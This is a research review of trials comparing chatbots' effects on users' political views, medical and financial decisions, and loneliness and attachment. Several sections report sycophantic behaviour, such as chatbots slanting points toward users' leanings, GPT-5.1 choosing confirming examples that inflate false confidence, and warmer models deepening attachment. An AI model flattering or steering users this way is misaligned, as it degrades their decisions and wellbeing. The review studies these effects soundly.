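The pattern was similar for each of the three chatbots, and allowing for differences between them did not improve the fit of the analysis. But the main results don't include estimates of the gaps between chatbots. Those estimates would be even less certain than the comparison with search, because only some of the users talked to each chatbot.

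Researching a topic moved people towards progressive views and away from conservative ones, about as much with search as with a chatbot. Without the search group, this shift would have looked like the effect of left-leaning chatbots.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to beliefs, which is surprising given the experiments on persuasion. One possible reason is that participants were completing a research task and rating specific factual claims, and beliefs about such claims may be harder to shift than opinions about policy. The researchers also note that they did not test models known for a strong political slant, which might have larger effects.

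### Political slant and brand names

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured the political positions of 43 models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. Most looked moderate overall, but only because their strong positions on particular topics offset each other. In a randomised experiment, voters who discussed a policy with a model moved towards that model's position by an average of 3.5 percentage points. This suggests that two models with opposing positions would move their users in opposite directions, but the result is an average over models, so it doesn't show this for any particular pair.

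*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found a similar pattern in conversations about the 2024 US presidential election with models that weren't told to persuade. Biden supporters and neutral voters tended to move further towards Biden when the model's answers favoured him more. The models leaned left overall. If rival models mostly lean the same way, they would push users in the same direction, which could be why *DeliberationBench* found so little difference. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' political biases were highly correlated.

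Models that write similar things could still affect people differently if users know which one they are reading. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied 1.67 million fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity. The chatbots agreed with professional fact-checkers about equally often, 54.5% of the time for Grok and 57.7% for Perplexity. When people knew which chatbot had written a fact-check, however, their responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

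Beliefs about a chatbot's politics can also weaken its influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested ChatGPT's ability to correct people's misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when researchers had first warned participants that its training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. Hewitt and colleagues hid the models' names, which made the comparison of the models themselves fairer but removed one way products might affect users differently.

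### Does the instruction create the differences?

Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 appeared both in *DeliberationBench* and in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the models were told to persuade and Claude led Grok by an average of 3.4 percentage points. *DeliberationBench* could easily have missed a gap of that size, because it spread 4,088 people over 12 topics, while Chen and colleagues recruited nearly 13,000 for two issues. The two studies therefore don't establish that the models differ only when told to persuade. Testing that would require a trial of the same models on the same issues, with and without the instruction.

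If the gap between models turns out to be smaller by default, there are several plausible explanations, all conjecture for now. One is that every effect shrinks when nobody tells the model to persuade, and the gaps shrink in proportion. For example, if two models move opinion by 20 and 16 points when told to persuade, and default effects are a quarter as large, the gap falls from 4 points to 1.

Alternatively, a model without a side to argue may supply facts for both sides. A model that is better at finding relevant facts would then strengthen both cases, and much of its advantage would cancel out. This would fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that a one-sided choice of facts makes views more extreme.

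Users also have more control over an ordinary discussion, so the arguments they see may depend more on what they ask than on which model they use. A developer could still create a large difference by training its model to favour one side or by giving it a hidden instruction to do so.

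## Do people decide better with one model than with another?

There is little evidence that people decide better with one model than with another, but few experiments have tested this. In a medical trial, people chose about equally well with each of three models, even though some gave much better answers than others when tested alone. In an economics trial, two GPT models had clearly different effects on people's choices only when the researchers told the models to be more flattering.

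*Decision quality* can be easier to judge than a change in political views. A tax bill has a correct total, and doctors can agree that a particular kind of headache needs emergency care, so researchers can score how close people come to the right answer. They can't do this for choices that depend on what someone wants, such as how much money to give to a stranger.

### Medical decisions with three models

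In a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this kind of decision with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read invented cases, such as a student who suddenly gets a very bad headache. For each case, they chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

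The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searched the web before replying) or a control group. Participants did not know which model they had. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the cases to the models with no person involved.

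| Group | Right action, model alone | Right action, with users | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition came up in conversation | Relevant conditions per user's answer (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | Same as control (p = 0.68) | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | Same as control (p = 0.56) | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | Same as control (p = 0.86) | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
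| Control | – | – | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

"Same as control" means no detectable difference. Across the trial, people chose the right action 43% of the time. All three chatbot groups did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times as high.

GPT-4o alone beat Llama 3 alone by 15.9 points on courses of action, but people using GPT-4o had no such lead over people using Llama 3. Bean and colleagues compared each group with the control, not with the groups using other models, but a rough calculation from their test statistics puts both groups within 2 points of the control and at most about 3 points from each other. The standard error of a gap between two groups of this size is about 2.9 points, so the 95% interval would stay below 9 points in either direction, which rules out a gap as large as the one between the models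 alone.

A smaller gap is still possible. If people followed the chatbot's recommendation 30% of the time and otherwise ignored it, GPT-4o's lead would shrink from 15.9 points to 4.8, and the researchers would have needed nearly 1,700 answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

GPT-4o's users named about 0.10 more relevant conditions per answer than Command R+'s users did, with an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.17. This is some evidence of a difference, but it is weaker than the interval suggests because the data allow several comparisons and many people contributed two answers.

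### How good advice gets lost

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full description, but when people described the case, a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of conversations. To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only 7 of those users mentioned more symptoms later. For example, one person playing a patient with gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

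Leaving out one detail can change the advice a model gives. Two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this case came from bleeding around the brain. One added that the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. The other left that out, and GPT-4o recommended lying down in a dark room.

A doctor would have asked how the headache started. Models may differ in how well they ask such questions, but a test that supplies the full case can't measure that difference. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises medical tests for starting after somebody has already turned a patient's vague worries into a clear description.

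More was lost between the chatbot's reply and the user's answer. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but no group of chatbot users named one in more than 34.5% of answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Command R+ raised a relevant condition most often, but its users named one least often. Its lead in raising them could be due to chance, but a model that finds the right answer doesn't necessarily convey it well to users.

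Users also need to notice when a model is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions using an AI tool that gave wrong answers to some questions. The tool made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. Two equally accurate models could therefore lead to different decisions if one model's mistakes sounded more convincing. The study used only one tool, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

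Liking a model is a poor guide to whether it helps. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, GPT-4o's users chose no better than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes. The other two models had no detectable effect on users' willingness to recommend chatbots.

A single accuracy score also gives all mistakes equal weight. Staying at home with a brain bleed is far worse than going to hospital with a cold, but both count as one wrong answer. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was, so a model that made them more cautious could prevent some dangerous delays but also lead to more needless visits. GPT-4o's users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group did, but the researchers did not consider the difference significant.

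### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, from August 2026, still cites the trial as recent evidence on how patients use chatbots.

Newer models probably have more medical knowledge, but that would help only a little with naming conditions, since the old models already did this almost perfectly when given the full case. Their advice on what to do had more room for improvement. A newer model might also produce better questions or clearer explanations, but only a trial with people would show whether this leads to better decisions.

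Users may have changed too, since many have had two more years of practice with chatbots. A repeat of the trial with new models could therefore find better decisions even if those models were no easier to use than the old ones. Researchers would need to include an old model in the new trial to separate the two explanations.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) involved people preparing for their own medical appointments in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two assistants that followed a structured process, so it tested product design rather than the choice between different companies' models.

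### Thirty decisions and two GPT models

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied a much wider range of choices. They recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on the person's preferences, such as splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock market fund.

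Participants first said which option they were leaning towards, such as savings or the fund. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chatbot, to talk to an ordinary one for about three minutes, or to talk to one given an added instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, also chosen at random.

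Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its points supporting the user's leaning. But people who leaned opposite ways ended up closer together, which Conlon and Schwardmann call *convergence*. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected such a chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

Without a chatbot, the choices of the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. In the savings task, for example, one group puts more into the fund and the other puts less. After the ordinary conversation, the group leaning towards the higher choice chose 0.113 standard deviations lower, and the other group chose 0.103 higher. The gap therefore changed by:

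−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

That is about a fifth of the original gap. With the more sycophantic instruction, the chatbot had no detectable effect on the gap.

People's choices can converge without improving. Two people who give different amounts to a stranger may both be choosing well, and a chatbot that brings them closer together may just be moving both towards its own answer. The seven tasks with correct answers are better evidence of whether the chatbot helped people decide better. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors on these tasks by 0.12 standard deviations (interval roughly 0.04 to 0.20).

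The chatbots also made people more certain of their choices. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one did in tasks without correct answers, but it brought no detectable gain in accuracy over the ordinary one in tasks with correct answers.

### Was the newer model better?

The two models had different effects on the gap between people who leaned opposite ways. The table shows the change in that gap, in standard deviations, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks. A negative number means the gap narrowed.

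| Chatbot's instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | p-value for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | −0.178 | −0.240 | 0.21 |
| More sycophantic | −0.094 | +0.030 | 0.015 |

With the ordinary instruction, GPT-5.2 brought people slightly closer together than GPT-4o did, but that difference could easily be due to chance. With the sycophantic instruction, GPT-4o still brought people closer together, but GPT-5.2 did not. The difference between the models changed by 0.186 standard deviations from one instruction to the other, with an interval of about 0.05 to 0.33 if the two rows are treated as independent, so the instruction probably did affect GPT-5.2 more. This may be because the newer model follows instructions more closely, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

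As in the persuasion experiments, the instruction affects how the models compare. If a company instructed GPT-5.2 to flatter users, its product might lose a benefit that the same instruction would only reduce in GPT-4o.

People preferred GPT-5.2 to the other model without knowing which one they were using. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable, and they were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again. It is unclear whether they also made better decisions with it, because Conlon and Schwardmann report the gain in accuracy only for the two models combined.

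Separate figures for each model probably wouldn't settle this either, because each model's ordinary version advised people on only about 590 decisions with a correct answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the models' effects on accuracy, that difference would have to be about 0.16 standard deviations, which is more than the average gain.

Both models also come from OpenAI, so the trial compares two versions of the same model family. The researchers found that the ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, but they did not measure how those models affect people's decisions.

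### A game that a chatbot made harder

An experiment with GPT-5.1 seems to point the other way. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people play a game of discovering a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone began with the example 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated how likely their guess was to be right and received another example from the chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many other rules fit 2-4-6, such as "each number is 2 more than the last".

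The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the chatbot. In one, GPT-5.1 ran the game with no instruction about which examples to choose, and 5.9% of players found the rule. In another, the chatbot showed random sets of even numbers from a prepared list, and 29.5% found it. The difference was 23.6 percentage points, with an interval from 13.2 to 34.0. More people dropped out of the random group, but not enough to explain a fivefold difference.

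Players who used the default GPT-5.1 did worse than those who saw random examples, but they were more confident in their guesses. Their average confidence rating rose by 5.4 points out of 100, while the other group's fell by 56.8 points.

Batista and Griffiths explain this with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs. Suppose a player thinks that "even numbers going up by 2" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. Suppose also that 10 sets of numbers fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one. The chatbot shows 8-10-12. If it drew this example at random from the sets that fit the true rule, the chance of seeing it was 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. The player should then believe the narrow rule with probability:

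(0.5 × 1/10) / (0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.99

But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it matched the player's guess, the player would have seen it whichever rule was true. The example then contains no information about which rule is right, and the probability should stay at 0.5. A player who doesn't realise this becomes almost certain that the guess is right. This can happen without lies or flattery, because the example is genuine and the player reasons correctly from a false assumption about how the chatbot chose it.

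The results fit this explanation. When the researchers told the chatbot to choose examples that confirmed the player's guess, 8.4% of players found the rule, close to the rate for the default GPT-5.1. The researchers call the two rates statistically equivalent, but their test allowed for a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, about twice the default group's success rate, so it is safer to say that they found no difference. When they told the chatbot to praise players, 11.8% found the rule, which is no worse than with the default. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the tone.

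### Can both results be right?

Both results can be true, partly because the two experiments compared chatbots with different things. The control group in Conlon and Schwardmann's trial had no help at all, while the comparison group in Batista and Griffiths's game received random examples, which are very good evidence about the rule. A chatbot can be better than no help and still much worse than unbiased evidence. Batista and Griffiths had no group that stopped after the first example, so they can't show whether GPT-5.1 left people worse off than no help would have. The medical trial used a third comparison, because its control group could search the web.

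The tasks also gave the models different ways to help. Someone working out a tax bill already has the facts, and a chatbot can do the sum or point out a mistake. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with correct answers, people converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to the right one. In the game, players had to work out the rule themselves, mainly from the examples. When every example fitted a player's guess, nothing in the conversation could show that the guess was wrong.

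Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and allow for it. In support, they found more convergence among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less often, though regular users may differ in other ways. Allowing for bias helps only if the chatbot provides some useful information. Their ordinary chatbot did, since 38% of the points it raised went against the user's leaning. But in the game, a player who recognized the bias in the examples could avoid false confidence and still not know the rule.

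This suggests that differences between models will be easier to find in some tasks than in others. In the game, about 100 players per group were enough to show that the choice of examples mattered. A model that chose more varied examples than GPT-5.1 might therefore help its users a great deal, but the experiment did not test any other developer's model. In the medical trial, so much information was lost in the conversations between users and chatbots that people using a model with clearly better advice did not make detectably better decisions about what to do.

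## Do models differ in their effect on loneliness, mood and attachment?

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to different developers' assistants for several weeks and then measured loneliness or mood. The closest study compared four assistants, but it had only about 22 people per assistant and measured attachment instead. Larger trials changed how a single model behaved, or compared chatbots with human company or no AI, so they can't show how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini differ. They do give good evidence that a warmer model makes people more attached to it, and fairly good evidence that the extra warmth doesn't make them less lonely.

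The three outcomes are easy to confuse. *Mood* here means how someone feels just before or after a conversation. *Loneliness* lasts longer, and researchers usually measure it with some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire about feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship. *Attachment* is a bond with the chatbot itself, which might show up as sadness when the conversations end. A chat could improve someone's mood and strengthen their attachment without changing how lonely they are.

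### Four assistants with 22 people each

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-week study from the summer of 2024. The researchers assigned people one of four chatbots (ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot or Inflection's Pi) and asked them to talk to it about personal matters, such as stress or a difficult relationship, for at least ten minutes a day. Of those who finished, 89 had used an assigned chatbot and another 60 had carried on using technology as usual. The researchers balanced the groups by gender, previous AI use and whether people reported a mental health condition.

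People who used an assistant this way became more attached to it. Their agreement that they felt attached to the AI rose by 61%, compared with 28% in the usual-use group. The 33-percentage-point gap is very uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 64. Their dependence on AI, which covers symptoms such as withdrawal and loss of control, rose no more than in the usual-use group. The researchers measured loneliness only before the study, when choosing participants.

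ChatGPT seems to stand out from the other assistants, but the evidence for a difference is weak. Its users' ratings of its empathy rose by 48 percentage points more than the usual-use group's ratings of AI did, compared with 29 for Copilot. Both rises were statistically significant and those for Gemini and Pi were not, but that doesn't show that the assistants differ. The gap between ChatGPT and Copilot is 19 points, with a standard error of about 16 if ratings varied as much within each small group as among all 89 people. ChatGPT also had the lowest empathy ratings at the start, which gave it more room to rise.

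The study had 22 people per assistant, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two assistants only if their effects differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their sample size limited what they could say about individual platforms.

### Making one model warmer

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which kept the model the same and varied how *relationship-seeking* it was. A relationship-seeking model presents itself as a social partner through warmth, self-disclosure or claims to have feelings. If a user mentions a bad day at work, a model that is low in relationship-seeking might list ways to manage stress, while one that is high in it might say it had been thinking about the user.

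The researchers used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and controlled its behaviour with a *steering vector*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer while it is writing a reply. If the model's numbers are *a* and the steering vector is *v*, the steered model continues with:

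a + λv

To find *v*, the researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a detached one. A computer then searched for the list of numbers that made the relationship-seeking replies more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. The multiplier λ sets how much of *v* is added. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. The experiment also used values of 0.5 and 1, which made the model more relationship-seeking, and −0.5 and −1, which made it more distant.

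A written instruction to be friendly could have had a similar effect, but users can undo an instruction by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In simulated conversations, such requests moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but moved strongly steered models by less than 0.25 points.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five doses. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

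### Liking it less and missing it more

People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the distant ones, by an average of 7.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but not more helpful. Engagement peaked at the moderate dose of 0.5, and people liked the model less at the full dose. Kirk and colleagues suggest that displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off when they go beyond what people expect from a machine.

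The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded. They scored 11 points higher on engagement than the distant versions in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Over time, people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the distant ones more so. A company that chose between them based on first impressions would overestimate how much people would prefer the relationship-seeking one a month later.

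Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished, which the researchers call *separation distress*. It was 6.04 points higher on a 100-point scale with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose during the month in every group, slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. They may have interpreted the question differently by then, so the rise is weaker evidence of deepening attachment than the gap between versions is.

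People also felt about 10 points better understood by the relationship-seeking versions, though this feeling declined over the month. They were 5.8 points (interval 3.2 to 8.5) more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. In the single-session trial, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on this intention a month later.

The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The moderate dose produced the most goodbyes, but they were also common with the coldest version, so the friendly and distant versions did not differ detectably on average. The behavioural evidence is therefore less clear than the ratings.

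For 23% of participants, separation distress rose over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell. Kirk and colleagues see this as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. The evidence is fairly weak, because they tested only for an increase, and their p-value of 0.025 would be about 0.05 in an ordinary two-sided test. The pattern is also a trend in participants' ratings and not a clinical diagnosis.

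Discussing personal matters with an AI may itself affect where people turn for support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a study conducted with OpenAI in which people did this for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3%, and their preference for AI rose by 11.6%.

### No detectable benefit after a month

Relationship-seeking improved people's mood immediately after a conversation. People who had used the friendlier versions felt 2.5 points more positive, out of 100, than those who had used the distant ones (interval 1.4 to 3.7). The researchers say this benefit wore off over the month, but their evidence is only that the improvement shrank significantly with the friendly versions and not with the distant ones.

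Longer-lasting wellbeing did not improve. The researchers combined questionnaires on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. After four weeks, users of the friendly and distant versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Both results would pass an equivalence test with a bound of 0.1 standard deviations, though nobody set that bound in advance. The trial still makes a large difference unlikely, which most null results in this field do not.

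The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). The personal group's emotional health was about the same as that of people in the single-session trial, so Kirk and colleagues suggest the group may have missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. That comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

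### From one Llama model to rival products

The researchers assigned the doses at random, so the differences in attachment must come from either the change to the model or chance. Two products that differed in the same way could also affect their users differently. But everyone in the trial used a version of the same Llama model, so the trial did not directly compare brands.

Rival products may also differ less than the versions in the trial did. The two relationship-seeking doses average 0.75 and the two distant ones average −0.75, so the 6-point gap in separation distress corresponds to a dose difference of 1.5. If distress changed linearly with dose, two products 0.2 apart would differ by less than 1 point. Because it actually follows a curve, the difference could be larger where the curve is steep and close to zero near the top. Two products on opposite sides of the peak could produce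 the same attachment while behaving quite differently.

Real products also differ in many ways at once. Even the steering vector changed more than warmth, since higher doses also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a wider range of doses than the trial used. Some of the extra attachment may therefore come from the model agreeing with people more.

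A trial with OpenAI's GPT-4o also suggests that changing a chatbot's manner has little effect on loneliness over four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal and open-ended). The assigned condition had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

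This result is less precise than the one from the Llama trial. With about 327 people for each way of communicating, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's starting scores would make small differences easier to detect. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether GPT-4o made people more or less lonely overall.

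People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. The technology news site 404 Media reports that higher daily use was associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use. But Fang and colleagues did not assign the extra use, so people who were already lonely or having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more.

### Chatbots, strangers and word games

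Other trials compared a chatbot with other activities. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia's psychology department, describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

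Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. But according to 404 Media, loneliness fell by only about 2% in both the Sam and journal groups over the two weeks, compared with 9% among those who texted another student. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suggests that with a chatbot, people have no chance to offer support in return.

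The difference between brief and lasting effects may explain why other researchers have reached more hopeful conclusions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment in which talking to a companion app eased loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did. People could feel less lonely around the time of a conversation and still be no less lonely a month later.

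In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could have missed quite large effects. An analysis of final scores alone would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Adjusting for starting scores would lower that effect size to about 0.25 if starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.8. The student trial had groups of a similar size.

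Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their social lives. The study did not vary how humanlike Replika was, so this doesn't establish that more humanlike models have larger effects. People who wanted company more also tended to see Replika as more human, and they may have differed in other ways. The Llama trial did vary the model. Relationship-seeking made AI seem more conscious to users, by 11 points out of 100, but had no detectable effect on their social health.

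The largest trial found that regular personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one such conversation a day for 28 days and the other half to carry on as usual. The AI group also became less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they nevertheless found their conversations pleasant, and gives the sample as 12,365 people.

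The size of this trial could explain why it found an effect when smaller ones did not. The researchers calculated in its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), that they could detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. But participants chose their own AI tools, so the trial can't show whether some did more harm than others.

### Two weeks without AI

Most people don't use chatbots mainly for company, and chatbots may affect their loneliness differently from that of people who do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT as their main assistant. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected. The researchers paid participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and a browser extension blocked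 access to 36 services.

Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day without it, with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16. People also had more contact with others in person, and some described asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The longer break had no detectable effect on emotional state or general wellbeing, whereas the students who talked to Sam had a change in mood but not in loneliness.

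About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which could have biased the estimate, although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Participants also knew what they had given up, so those who expected to socialise more without AI may have made more effort to do so. The Llama trial was less exposed to this problem because everybody in it used a chatbot and only the chatbot's behaviour differed.

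The table compares the trials that measured loneliness. "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| Comparison | People | Length | UCLA questionnaire | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly or distant Llama model | 2,028 | 4 weeks | 8 questions, combined with other scales | No detectable difference in social health (0.04 SD) |
| Nine conditions with GPT-4o | 981 | 4 weeks | 8 questions | No detectable difference |
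| Texting a student, chatbot or journal | 296 | 2 weeks | Full scale or a version of it | Down 9% with a student, 2% with the others |
| Replika or word games | 183 | 3 weeks | 20 questions | No detectable difference |
| Daily personal AI conversations or usual habits | 12,365 | 4 weeks | 3 questions, plus a direct question | Lonelier with AI |
| Two weeks or one day without AI | 625 | 2 weeks | Full scale or a version of it | 0.10 SD less lonely after two weeks |

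The two trials that found AI use increasing loneliness are broadly compatible with the ones that found no difference, because an effect of around 0.1 standard deviations would have been very hard to detect in the Replika or student trials. The student trial's results are percentages, though, which can't be compared directly with effects in standard deviations. The Llama and GPT-4o trials compared chatbots only with other chatbots, so they didn't test the effect of using a chatbot against not using one.

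If using AI at all changes loneliness by only about 0.1 standard deviations, switching from one assistant to another would probably change it by less. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a trial would need about 6,300 people per model using final scores alone, or about 2,300 if starting scores predicted final scores well. Attachment looks easier to study, because differences were clear in the Llama trial with about 400 people per dose.

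The difference between assistants could be larger if some reduced loneliness while others increased it. This is possible because a chatbot can encourage people to connect with each other. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), 486 students took part in a six-week trial of a wellbeing app that encouraged actions such as expressing gratitude to someone. Loneliness fell faster among students who used the app than among those on a waiting list. The researchers suspect that these real-world actions contributed.

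If Zhao and colleagues are right that assistants replace the small requests people used to make of each other, the most useful model, rather than the friendliest, could leave its users loneliest, because they would have less reason to ask anyone else for help.

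## Can tests of a model's behaviour predict its effect on users?

Behavioural tests can show where to look for differences between models' effects on users, but there is little evidence that they can predict how large those differences are. Their main advantage is that they are easier to run than trials. A trial comparing two assistants' effects on loneliness could need thousands of people per model, whereas researchers have scored 100 models for warmth by sending each one the same 100 messages.

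A score used in this way is a *surrogate measure*, an easily measured quantity that takes the place of the outcome that matters. Medical researchers often judge a drug by whether it lowers blood pressure, since counting strokes would take years. They can do this because a great deal of evidence links blood pressure to strokes. Much less evidence links what chatbots write to what happens to their users.

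### A prediction in two steps

The first step is to show that model A does more of something than model B, such as agreeing with users. The second is to show in an experiment that this behaviour changes an outcome. Multiplying the two results gives a prediction:

expected gap in outcome = (A's score − B's score) × effect of one point of the behaviour

Suppose model A scores 10 points higher than model B for sycophancy, and each extra point makes people 0.2 points less willing to apologise after an argument. A's users should then be 2 points less willing to apologise than B's.

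This works only if the models treat real users as they treat the tester. They may not, since Wang and colleagues found that models' rankings through the API only partly matched their rankings in the chat window. Each point on the behaviour's scale must also have the same effect in A and B as it had in the experiment, and any other differences between A and B must cancel out or not affect the outcome.

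A test of a model's behaviour can fail to predict its effect on users if they adjust for that behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a simple mathematical model of this, illustrated here with invented numbers. A user is deciding how much of $1,000 to put in a stock market fund and is leaning towards a large amount. The evidence available to both chatbots points to $500. Chatbot A slants its answer by $100 towards the user's leaning and recommends $600, while chatbot B slants its answer by $50 and recommends $550. Regular users know their chatbot's habits, so A's users subtract $100, B's subtract $50, and both arrive at $500. A would score as twice as sycophantic on a behavioural test, but both groups make the same choice.

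The slant matters when it differs from what the user expects. A regular user of B who tries A will subtract only $50 and end up at $550. A short trial that gives people an unfamiliar chatbot could therefore overstate the difference between two products' regular users.

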